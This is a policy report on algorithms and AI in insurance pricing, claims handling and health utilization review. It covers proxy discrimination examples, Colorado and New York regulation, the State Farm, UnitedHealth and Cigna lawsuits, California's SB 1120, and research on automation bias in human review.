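An invented example shows the difference. Two areas have the same number of customers, and in both of them the expected cost is $400 for a member of group A and $600 for a member of group B. Group B makes up 20% of area 1 and 80% of area 2. A model blind to group charges the average cost in each area:

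area 1: 0.80 × $400 + 0.20 × $600 = $440

area 2: 0.20 × $400 + 0.80 × $600 = $560

The area itself has no effect on anyone's cost. The model's price is $120 higher in area 2 only because more members of group B live there. With a fixed mix of 50% A and 50% B, the price is $500 in both areas.

| Pricing method | Area 1 | Area 2 | Average paid by A | Average paid by B | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
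| Best estimate, using group | $400 for A, $600 for B | $400 for A, $600 for B | $400 | $600 | $0 |
| Blind to group | $440 | $560 | $464 | $536 | $80 |
| Fixed 50/50 mix | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 | $100 |

The correction raises the typical error (the root mean square difference between what people pay and their own expected cost) from $80 to $100. The insurer still collects the same total because the two groups are equally large overall. If area 1 had three times as many customers as area 2, group B would be 35% of the total and the average cost would be $470. A 50/50 mix would then overcharge customers by an average of $30, so the insurer would have to use a different mix.

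The correction does not always make the groups' average prices equal. Suppose wildfire adds $100 to everyone's expected cost in area 2. The corrected prices would be $500 in area 1 and $600 in area 2. Group B would still pay more on average, $580 against $520, because the method removes the part of the price that comes from guessing the group but keeps the part that comes from wildfire.

For this reason, a price can be free of proxy discrimination and still fail other tests of fairness. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, built an example in which the permitted facts fully determine the distribution of a customer's costs, so knowing the protected characteristic would add nothing. They then applied three common tests:

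- Statistical parity requires the distribution of prices to be the same in every group.
- Equalized odds requires the same distribution of prices for people in different groups who have the same actual claims.
- Predictive parity requires the same distribution of claims for people in different groups who pay the same price.

The price failed all three because the permitted facts were correlated with the protected characteristic, as they often are in real portfolios. The researchers also found that statistical parity could force one company to drop a fact that its competitor could keep, just because their mixes of customers differed. Their example shows that if a regulator orders insurers to "test for bias" without naming a test, the results will measure different things. The example is deliberately artificial, and it does not show that the tests are useless.

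### The cost in accuracy and who should bear it

Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, studied the trade-off between accurate prices and similar treatment of groups. An insurer can merge price classes to make their mix of groups more alike, but it then charges the same price to people with different expected costs. The researchers calculated how alike the classes can become before some customers must pay more or less than the price for their own risk. They also found that the loss of accuracy can differ greatly between two sets of classes with equally similar mixes of groups, so regulators can't use that similarity alone to judge how much less accurate a rule would make prices.

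In the two-area example, the correction raises premiums by $60 for everyone in area 1, including members of group B, and lowers them by $60 for everyone in area 2, including members of group A. An actuary could object that area 1 is subsidizing area 2, whose customers cost more to insure on average. The traditional standard, actuarial fairness, sets each premium equal to the expected loss, as *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) explains.

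Competition makes the problem worse. If one insurer charges $500 everywhere and a rival charges $440 in area 1, the rival will attract the customers there. The first insurer is left with customers in area 2, who pay $500 but cost $560 on average. Insurers call this adverse selection, and it is a good reason to apply any correction to the whole market at once. A market-wide rule would not remove the problem entirely, because some people in area 1 might buy less insurance at the higher price.

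Consumer advocates can reply that the blind model was never accurate for individuals. A member of group A in area 2 has an expected cost of $400 but pays $560, which is the correct average for the area, because neighbors with higher expected costs raise that average.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comment Letter on NY DFS Circular on Use of AI* (2024) supports prices based on the risk the customer poses. It also calls for requiring insurers to search for less discriminatory algorithms and use them. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported Colorado's effort to prevent unfair discrimination and commented on the design of its test. Both sides therefore accept risk-based prices and some testing, but they can still disagree about how much accuracy an insurer should give up and who has to prove that a fairer model exists.

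Sometimes an insurer can avoid the trade-off by measuring the cause of the difference. If members of group B cost more because they drive farther, a model that includes mileage can charge each person for the miles they drive. Group membership then adds nothing to the prediction, nor does an area that served only as a proxy for it. Proposition 103 pushes auto insurers toward this approach by making mileage a mandatory factor. Avoiding the trade-off is much harder when nobody knows the cause or the insurer cannot lawfully measure it.

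### Studies of what people pay

The two best-known American studies of auto premiums reached different conclusions, partly because they addressed different questions. In *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas With the Same Risk*, an investigation by ProPublica and Consumer Reports, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2017) compared quotes with insurers' average payouts by ZIP code in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas. Every quote was for the same 30-year-old woman with a safe driving record.

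In Illinois, 33 of 34 companies charged at least 10% more, on average, in minority ZIP codes than in whiter ones with similar risk. The differences in California were smaller and confined to the riskiest areas, but eight insurers there charged over 10% more in minority neighborhoods. California's insurance department disputed the method. The study used industry-wide average payouts, so an individual insurer's customers in a ZIP code might have cost it more or less. The study is strong evidence that prices did not match average losses, but weaker evidence of the reasons for the mismatch.

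For *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), the Federal Trade Commission matched data on individual policies from five insurers with information on race and ethnicity. It then measured how predicted risk changed when insurers added credit scores to their predictions. The scores raised the average predicted risk of African American customers by 10% and of Hispanic customers by 4.2%. When the commission's economists estimated the effect again, controlling for race, ethnicity and income, the increases fell only slightly, to 8.9% and 3.5%.

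This method is close to the one Lindholm and colleagues published fifteen years later. By their definition, roughly a tenth of the increase for African Americans came from the score acting as a proxy. Under statistical parity, almost all of the increase would count as bias, since groups would still pay different amounts on average. The results also call for caution because the insurers supplied the data voluntarily. California does not allow credit scores in auto rating, so the numbers do not describe its market, but the department could ask insurers to run the same comparison on the factors the state does allow.

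### Estimating race from names and addresses

Such comparisons require information on race that insurers usually don't have. Asking customers would be simplest, but many would decline or worry about how the company would use their answers. The neural network that Lindholm and colleagues designed needs this information for only some customers. In a test on artificial data, it was about as accurate as a conventional network when the information was complete, and much more accurate when a large part was missing.

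In practice, analysts often estimate race. Colorado's insurance regulator chose a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding for a draft rule in 2023. It starts with the share of people in each group who have a given surname, and updates this with the person's first name and address:

P(race | surname, first name, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(address | race)

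The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the analyst rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, so the odds that a person with that surname is Black are 2 to 3. If the state's Black residents are three times as likely as its white residents to live on that person's block, the odds become 2 to 1. If the person's first name is also twice as common among Black people as among white people, the odds become 4 to 1, which is an 80% probability that the person is Black. The calculation assumes that names and addresses are unrelated within each racial group, which is only roughly true.

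If these probabilities are accurate, one in five people with an 80% estimate is white. Analysts can use the probabilities directly or assign a group to everyone above a cutoff. A higher cutoff produces fewer false assignments but misses more people. Baines and Courchane (2014), in *Fair Lending*, tested a version without first names on mortgage borrowers, whose race lenders record. With a cutoff of 80%, it correctly identified fewer than 25% of the African American borrowers. A lenders' trade group, which had an interest in showing the method's weaknesses, commissioned the study, but other researchers have also found more errors for Black people than for some other groups. Voicu (2018), in *Using First Name Information to Improve Race and Ethnicity Classification*, found that adding first names helped, especially in identifying Black people. Neither study measured the error rate for California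 insurance customers.

Errors usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 82% of Black applicants. If 30% of the people it labels Black are white, and 10% of those it labels white are Black, the measured gap is:

8 points × (1 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 4.8 points

This assumes that labeling errors are unrelated to approval. If the model penalizes certain neighborhoods, white residents there are more likely both to be labeled Black and to be rejected, which can make the gap look larger instead. A regulator that sets a threshold should therefore also check how accurate the labels are.

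### Colorado's law and its unfinished test

Colorado has gone further than California in legislation. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) defines unfair discrimination to include the use of external consumer data, or a model based on it, when three conditions hold. The data must correlate with a protected characteristic such as race, the use must have a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic, and this outcome must exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses. External consumer data is information, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and homeownership, that supplements the facts insurers traditionally use. The law does not require insurers to ask customers for their race.

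The third condition is the hardest to apply. In the two-area example, the blind prices equal the average losses in each area, so an insurer could argue that they do not exceed any reasonable correlation. A critic could answer that the correlation disappears after controlling for group membership.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* proposed a fixed procedure for life insurers to test for racial bias. Each insurer would have estimated applicants' race and compared approval rates for Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with those for white applicants. The comparison could control for age, gender, tobacco use, policy type and amount of coverage. A gap in approval rates would have required more work if it was statistically significant (p < 0.05) and at least five percentage points wide. For premiums, the criteria were a statistically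 significant difference from white customers and a rate at least 5% above the average for all policies.

An insurer over the threshold would then have fitted two models, one with estimated race and one without. If the weight on any external data source differed between them, the draft treated that source as unfairly discriminatory and required the insurer to fix the problem. In the two-area example, group B pays $536, 7.2% above the average, so the insurer would have to fit the two models, but they would not identify area as a proxy. Both models predict the premium, and the blind premium depends only on area, so area keeps its weight of $120 in the model that includes group. If the models predicted claim costs instead, area's weight would fall to zero in that model, revealing that area is a proxy.

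The procedure also set no minimum size for the difference between the two models. Adding a variable almost always changes the other weights a little when a model fits the premiums only approximately, so a large insurer could fail over a trivial change. A small insurer might have too few applicants for a serious gap to be statistically significant. The draft treated race as a yes-or-no variable without specifying a cutoff for the estimates. Colorado has not adopted the draft.

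The rules in force mostly concern how insurers manage their models. Colorado extended them in 2025 from life insurers to auto and health insurers (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*). The regulation does not cover home insurers, but the 2021 law's general ban on unfair discrimination does. The Casualty Actuarial Society notes that the new version mentions telematics, the data that cars or phones collect about driving.

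The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers that use external consumer data to keep a current inventory of data sources and models, monitor their performance, and have the board or a board committee oversee the system. Insurers remain responsible when a vendor supplies the data or model. Life insurers must report on their compliance every December 1. Auto and health insurers must do so every July 1, starting in 2026. An officer must sign the report, which can be at most ten pages. An insurer that cannot attest to compliance must submit a plan to correct the problem.

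The regulation also requires insurers to describe the quantitative tests mandated by the state, but the state has not yet specified any. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) initially waived this requirement only for life insurers' 2024 and 2025 reports. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a version reissued on June 10, 2026, extends the waiver to auto and health insurers until the state adopts testing rules. Five years after the law passed, Colorado can therefore inspect an insurer's procedures in detail but has no standard numerical test for comparing insurers.

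*Senate Bill 26-189*, Colorado's newer law on automated decisions in general, adds little here, because an insurer subject to the state's 2021 insurance law automatically counts as complying with it in its insurance business.

### New York's three-step assessment

New York regulates through guidance. Its Department of Financial Services adopted Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on July 11, 2024, to explain what it expects from insurers that use AI or external consumer data in underwriting and pricing. The letter does not cover claims handling. Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024) notes that the letter's definition of external data also excludes motor vehicle reports and prescription drug data, among other records.

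An insurer has to check whether external data serves as a proxy for a protected class. If it finds such a correlation, it must determine whether a legitimate business need requires the data, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). The insurer must also carry out and document a wider assessment, which another law firm, Alston & Bird (2024), describes as mandatory. The assessment has three steps:

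1. The insurer determines whether the system has disproportionate adverse effects on a protected class.
2. If it does, the insurer determines whether there is a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation for the difference.
3. If there is, the insurer searches for a less discriminatory variable or method that would still reasonably meet its business needs.

Gaul and Potesky (2024) explain in *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance* that an insurer that keeps using the system must repeat the third step every year. In the two-area example, an insurer could pass the second step by showing that average losses differ between the areas. It would then have to consider whether mileage or another direct measure of risk could replace area. Consumer Reports asked for a similar search, but wanted a proactive duty to look for alternatives and adopt them.

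Unlike Colorado's draft, New York's approach leaves insurers free to choose their methods. McDermott's *NYDFS Proposes Guidance on AI, External Consumer Data Use* reports that the draft letter of January 2024 listed several measures they could use, including adverse impact ratios, denial odds ratios and marginal effects. The choice can change how serious a gap looks. If an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 82% of Black applicants, the difference is eight percentage points. The adverse impact ratio, which divides the lower approval rate by the higher one, is 0.91, above the 0.80 that US employment regulators often use as a warning line. But the odds of denial are almost twice as high for Black applicants, at 18 to 82 compared with 10 to 90. An insurer that can pick its measure after seeing the results could report any of these, so California would get more comparable answers if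 it named the measures in advance.

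## Claims, health coverage decisions and human review

Customers file claims after they have paid their premiums and when they already have a flooded kitchen or need an operation, so a delay can do nearly as much harm as a denial. California regulates claims decisions mainly through general rules on settling claims and a 2024 law on software in health coverage.

### A home or auto claim, from report to settlement

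The couple in the Sierra Nevada foothills report their burst pipe through the insurer's app. Software can turn their message into a claim record by picking out the date, the cause and the rooms affected. If they mention that the floor had felt soft for a few days beforehand, a language model might record the cause as a slow leak, which their policy may not cover. The adjuster decides what caused the damage, but won't know that the message was ambiguous if they read only the record.

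The couple then upload photographs. An image model identifies the damaged surfaces and estimates how much needs repair, and a pricing program adds local labor and material costs. For a car, the model would identify the damaged panels and suggest whether to repair or replace each one. A photograph can't show water inside a wall or a bent bracket behind a bumper, so someone has to decide whether the damage needs an inspection.

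If the software prices the visible damage at $11,000 when the full repair costs $18,000, the insurer will offer the couple $8,500 after the $2,500 deductible, instead of the $15,500 they should get. Because the deductible stays the same, an estimate that is 39% too low makes the payment 45% too low. A contractor who opens the wall can ask the insurer for more, and the adjuster decides whether to pay it.

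Other models sort the claims. One may predict which are simple enough to pay quickly and which need an experienced adjuster. Another may score the risk of fraud from signs such as a very new policy or a photograph that has appeared in an earlier claim. Managers choose the score at which a claim goes to the company's fraud investigators, who decide what to do with each claim they receive. That cutoff affects far more customers than any one investigator's decision, so an examiner should ask who set it and why.

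Software can suggest a settlement based on what the insurer paid for similar losses. If the insurer used to underpay for water damage, a model fitted to those payments will suggest underpaying again. An insurer could also build a model to predict the lowest offer a customer is likely to accept, which may be much less than the insurer owes under the policy. The adjuster still chooses the offer, but may well start from the suggested figure. About a quarter of the insurers in the NAIC's auto survey used AI to help determine settlements.

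### What the claims rules require

California's Fair Claims Settlement Practices Regulations apply whether an adjuster or a program handles a claim. An insurer has 15 days to acknowledge a claim and begin investigating. The insurer generally has 40 days after receiving proof of the claim to accept or deny it, and must pay within 30 days of accepting. If it needs longer to decide, it must explain why in writing every 30 days. It must give written reasons for a denial and may not make an unreasonably low offer.

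The insurer must also keep files from which the department can reconstruct what happened and when. If software helped decide a claim, a useful file would include the score, the model version and any changes the adjuster made. An insurer that keeps only the final letter would have trouble showing that its investigation was fair. The commissioner can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for each unfair act, or up to $10,000 if the act was willful.

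An insurer that suspects fraud can take 80 days instead of 40 if it has a reasonable basis for its suspicion, supported by specific information that the department can review. It doesn't have to tell the customer about the suspicion, so an honest customer may see only repeated requests for receipts, without knowing that a fraud score prompted them.

### Why most fraud flags can be wrong

In a hypothetical example, an insurer uses a tool to screen 10,000 claims, 2% of which are fraudulent. The tool flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the legitimate ones.

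| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

About three flags in four are wrong, because 5% of the many honest claims is more than 80% of the few fraudulent ones. If 10% of the claims were fraudulent, the same tool would flag 800 fraudulent claims and 450 honest ones, and most flags would be right. A vendor's test on a sample with unusually many fraudulent claims can therefore make a tool look much better than it will be in ordinary use.

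As with the roof scores, overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance. This tool classifies 94.7% of the claims correctly, but a tool that never flagged any claim would get 98% right.

The flags help investigators decide where to look. A random sample of 650 claims would be expected to include 13 fraudulent ones, while the 650 flagged claims include 160. But a flag that is wrong three times in four is poor evidence for denying a claim. A score probably would not count as specific information under the claims regulations either, unless it came with something an investigator could check, such as the reused photograph.

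If the investigators defer to the tool, 490 honest customers suffer. Holding each of their claims for an extra 40 days would add 19,600 days of waiting. If the insurer denied the flagged claims and each was worth $15,500, it would withhold about $7.6 million from honest customers to avoid paying $2.5 million to dishonest ones. The insurer would save money on both groups, at least until customers complained or sued, so it has a weaker incentive to correct false flags than to catch fraud.

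### Huskey v. State Farm

The main lawsuit over such screening is in Illinois. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner, sued State Farm in December 2022, and Riian Wynn, who is also Black, joined in March 2023. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) by Judge Virginia Kendall of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois summarizes their allegations. Wynn says that a storm similarly damaged her roof and that of a white neighbor, who was also insured by State Farm. She alleges that her claim took about three months longer to resolve than the neighbor's, required more paperwork and ended with less coverage.

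The plaintiffs allege that State Farm has used algorithms since at least 2018 to predict fraud and decide which claims to pay immediately. They say the tools rely on information correlated with race, or learn from biased historical data, so Black customers face more suspicion.

They also allege that fraud models can reinforce their own mistakes. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 fraudulent claims, but investigators catch 80 in one and 40 in the other because the model sends them to the first more often. The insurer's records will then show twice as much fraud in the first neighborhood, and a model trained on those records will send investigators there even more often. An insurer can detect this problem by investigating a random sample of claims that the model did not flag.

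The plaintiffs' statistical evidence is a 2021 survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest:

| Experience with State Farm | White customers | Black customers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim processed within a month | 39% | 30% |
| Asked for additional material | 46% | 64% |
| Three or more interactions with employees | 49% | 58% |

The difference in paperwork is the clearest, with a less than 1% probability of arising by chance. The difference in interactions does not reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The survey is evidence of unequal treatment, but it can't show the cause. Biased adjusters or differences in the kinds of damage could produce the same gaps without any software.

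State Farm denies the allegations. A spokesman said the company was committed to treating all customers fairly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag*.

In September 2023, Kendall dismissed two of the claims but let a third proceed under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination. At that stage the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true, so the ruling is not a finding that State Farm discriminated.

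The parties next disputed whether the tools exist. In February 2024, Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani limited the first phase of discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, to algorithmic tools that separate suspicious or complex claims from simple ones. State Farm had wanted to limit it to machine learning and AI, which the judge considered too narrow. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, Harjani wrote 14 months into the lawsuit that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether any such tools existed, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure". An insurance employee filling out California's survey, due by December 30, could easily be just as unsure whether their company has such tools.

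As of February 2026, discovery was continuing, and the court had not decided whether the case could go forward as a class action.

The lawsuit relies on disparate impact, a legal theory that does not require proof of intent to discriminate. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development has proposed removing its disparate-impact regulation, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group that opposes the change. Courts would then interpret the law without the regulation, but its removal would not by itself end the case, because the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

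### A treatment request, from doctor to insurer

Suppose a doctor wants to order a scan of a patient's injured knee. The doctor's office sends the insurer codes for the scan and the diagnosis, along with notes on the patient's condition. Software checks the patient's coverage and compares the request with the insurer's clinical criteria, which might require six weeks of physical therapy first. Clinical staff set those criteria. If the request meets them, the software can approve it in seconds.

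Otherwise, a nurse usually reads the file and either approves the scan or refers the request to a physician, who decides whether to deny it. If a language model summarizes a long set of notes and leaves out the physical therapy, the nurse and the physician may both see a request that appears to fail the criteria. Patients can appeal a denial to the insurer and then, for coverage that California regulates, ask for an independent medical review by outside doctors.

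Insurers carry out utilization review before treatment, during a stay in a hospital or nursing facility, or after treatment. A mistake before treatment may leave the patient without care. During a stay, a mistake may mean the patient has to leave early or start paying. After treatment, it may mean the patient has to pay for care already received.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict is about reviews during nursing home stays. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he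 died. Potter is a former executive at the health insurer Cigna and a critic of the industry.

nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the tool in place of physicians to deny coverage. Potter also describes internal documents, which the news organization STAT reported on, that set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. Employees who missed it risked discipline. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours.

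UnitedHealth Group disputes this account in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The company says that a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, follows the patient's progress and can approve more care but cannot deny it. If the coordinator can't determine that further care is medically necessary, the case goes to a medical director, a physician who reviews that patient's clinical information. UnitedHealth says that only medical directors deny care, and that they do so under Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

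The company says coordinators use the tool to plan a patient's discharge, such as by arranging help at home or ordering safety equipment, and to help choose dates for medical necessity reviews, although the final schedule depends on their clinical judgment. The tool could therefore influence denials even if UnitedHealth's account is accurate. If it predicts a 17-day stay, the coordinator may schedule a review for around day 17, and a patient who recovers more slowly is more likely to face a decision while still needing care. That timing would not show that the physician's decision was wrong or that the company broke its contract.

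The 90% error rate that news reports often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, in which the plaintiffs allege that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, this would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. These figures don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be well below 90%, but many sick people with strong cases may also have given up.

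Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed about one in ten denials overall. Some reversals may have followed new medical records, but one in ten is still a substantial share given that patients did not appeal about 88% of the denials.

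In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived. The case now concerns whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much of its material on how it developed and used nH Predict, including records on employee incentives and internal oversight, but not the source code. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but UnitedHealth introduced the contractor and the tool together, so it doesn't show which of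 them caused the increase. The judge left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

The parties have since argued about damages. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs say members overpaid for plans that did not provide the kind of review they promised. UnitedHealth wants to add the defense that customers cannot sue over rates filed with a regulator. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to request class certification. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

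California's insurance department has little authority over this dispute because federal law governs Medicare Advantage. The federal Medicare agency told insurers in February 2024 that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending a patient's care.

### Cigna and PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a simpler system that compares the procedure on a medical bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna does not ordinarily cover. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors used the system to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". According to Potter, the pace alleged in the complaint was about one claim a second. A doctor working at that pace would not have time to open a patient's file.

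Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna has called the lawsuit baseless and said that only a small subset of services go through PxDx. Cigna has also described the system as simple code matching, not AI, and pointed out that the review takes place after treatment. Under a narrow definition of AI, an insurer could leave such a system out of its answers to California's survey, even though the system may affect many more patients than a sophisticated model does.

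Patients filed the California lawsuit in July 2023, and Judge Dale Drozd narrowed it in March 2025. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx, after the company submitted a sworn statement from one of its medical staff. Patients cannot check before they sue whether PxDx processed a particular claim, because only Cigna's records could show this.

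Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 12. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated August 24. The two sides have agreed to coordinate witness questioning with a similar class action in Connecticut, so that each Cigna witness testifies only once. As of August, the California court had not decided whether Cigna's doctors gave the claims a proper review.

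### What SB 1120 requires

California passed a law on such reviews, *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), while these cases were under way. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2025. The law bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case, may make that determination. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

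The law also sets conditions on the software that supports these decisions:

- It must use the patient's own clinical information, and may not rely solely on data about a group of people.
- It may not replace a health care provider's decision-making, or discriminate unlawfully.
- The insurer must periodically review how well it performs, and regulators must be able to inspect it.

Under this law, a tool like nH Predict could still provide an estimate, but an insurer could not end a patient's care just because similar patients had gone home by then.

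The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer can't avoid it by describing a system as code matching. Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* explains that the law appears to apply to reviews before, during and after treatment. It also appears to apply to specialized insurers such as dental plans.

California's Department of Managed Health Care and Department of Insurance each enforce the law for the coverage they regulate. A willful violation of the law governing managed care plans is a crime. The Department of Insurance issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) to explain the requirements to the insurers it regulates and the companies they hire.

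The law leaves open how thoroughly a physician must review a case when an insurer uses software. It lists what the physician must consider but sets no minimum time. Signing a batch of denials at one per second clearly isn't enough, but it is harder to say whether two minutes is enough if the physician reads a summary written by a language model and a suggested denial.

It is also unclear what counts as a delay by software. Suppose a program approves 70% of requests immediately and queues the rest for nurses. Patients in the queue wait longer than the others, but perhaps no longer than everyone waited before. An insurer could reasonably argue that the program has delayed nobody. That argument would be much weaker if the insurer had also cut the number of nurses because it expected the program to handle most requests.

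SB 1120 does not apply to home or auto insurance. The couple with the burst pipe can insist on a fair investigation and written reasons under the claims regulations, but they have no equivalent right to a decision by a licensed professional.

### The insurers' case for automation

Insurers have good reasons to automate some of this work. Many claims are small and undisputed, and a customer with a cracked windshield gains nothing from waiting for an adjuster. Paying simple claims quickly also gives adjusters more time for complicated ones. In health coverage, most of the automation that insurers report helps patients directly. Far more insurers in the NAIC's survey reported AI for approving requests than for denying them.

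A group of large health insurers pledged in 2025 that by 2027 they would give at least 80% of approvals in real time when doctors submit complete electronic requests. If they keep this pledge, it would be a large improvement for patients who now wait days for an approval, but the speed of approvals would not show whether denials were correct.

People are also less consistent than customers might assume. *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes an experiment in which an insurance company asked its claims adjusters to value the same cases independently. Two adjusters typically differed by 43% of the average of their figures, for example by valuing the same loss at $15,700 and $24,300. Most customers never learn that a different adjuster would have paid them thousands of dollars more. A conventional model would at least give the same figure each time it valued the same case.

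A consistent model can still be inaccurate. If it undervalues water damage by 20%, it will do so for every customer, while the errors of different adjusters partly cancel out. Insurers can measure these errors by having independent experts value a sample of claims and comparing their figures with both the model's and the adjusters'. Regulators would learn more from this comparison than from an insurer's statement of how many hours automation saved.

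UnitedHealth Group also notes in its court filing that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control spending, and that the federal government regards utilization review as a way to reduce inappropriate care. Unnecessary treatment raises premiums and can harm patients. These points support utilization review, but they support using software only to the extent that the software distinguishes unnecessary care from necessary care.

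### Whether human reviewers correct the software

Insurers often answer worries about automation by saying a person makes the final decision. How well this protects customers depends on how often that person notices a mistake. The best experiments on this are from medicine and child welfare, so they can only suggest how claims adjusters would behave.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. Even the very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions in many cases that they could probably have judged correctly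 on their own.

Explaining an AI model's output may not help reviewers spot its mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. It rose by about three percentage points with help from a standard model and fell by about 11 points with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Showing some clinicians which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced the biased model made little difference, even though the highlighted parts were often irrelevant to the diagnosis.

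Reviewers do better in some real workplaces. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare office where a technical fault had caused a screening tool to display some incorrect risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had other information about the families and had learned to use it. A claims adjuster is in a similar position when they read the whole file rather than only a score and a summary.

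Adding a person also doesn't guarantee a better result than using the software alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were mainly in decision tasks. The combination tended to help when the people alone did better than the AI alone. This suggests that insurers should reserve human review for cases where the reviewer knows something the software doesn't, such as what a contractor found inside a wall.

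Working conditions can also discourage adjusters from overriding the software. An adjuster who overrides a fraud flag may have to justify it in writing and will be blamed if the claim turns out to be fraudulent, while one who accepts a wrong flag may never hear about the mistake because the customer gives up. If an insurer also sets a target for agreement with the software, as the documents described by STAT suggest naviHealth did, its employees have a reason to suppress the disagreements that make human review useful.

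An insurer can reduce these problems by having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the score. It can also mix in old claims whose correct outcome it knows, deliberately put wrong flags on some of them, and count how many of the wrong flags its reviewers catch.

An examiner who knows how often the software is wrong can also learn from how often reviewers override it. In the fraud example, perfect investigators would clear 490 of the 650 flagged claims, or 75%. If an insurer tells the department that a person reviews every flag, but its records show that reviewers clear 5%, then they have cleared at most 33 claims and at least 457 honest customers remain under suspicion.

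## Internal controls and technology bought from vendors

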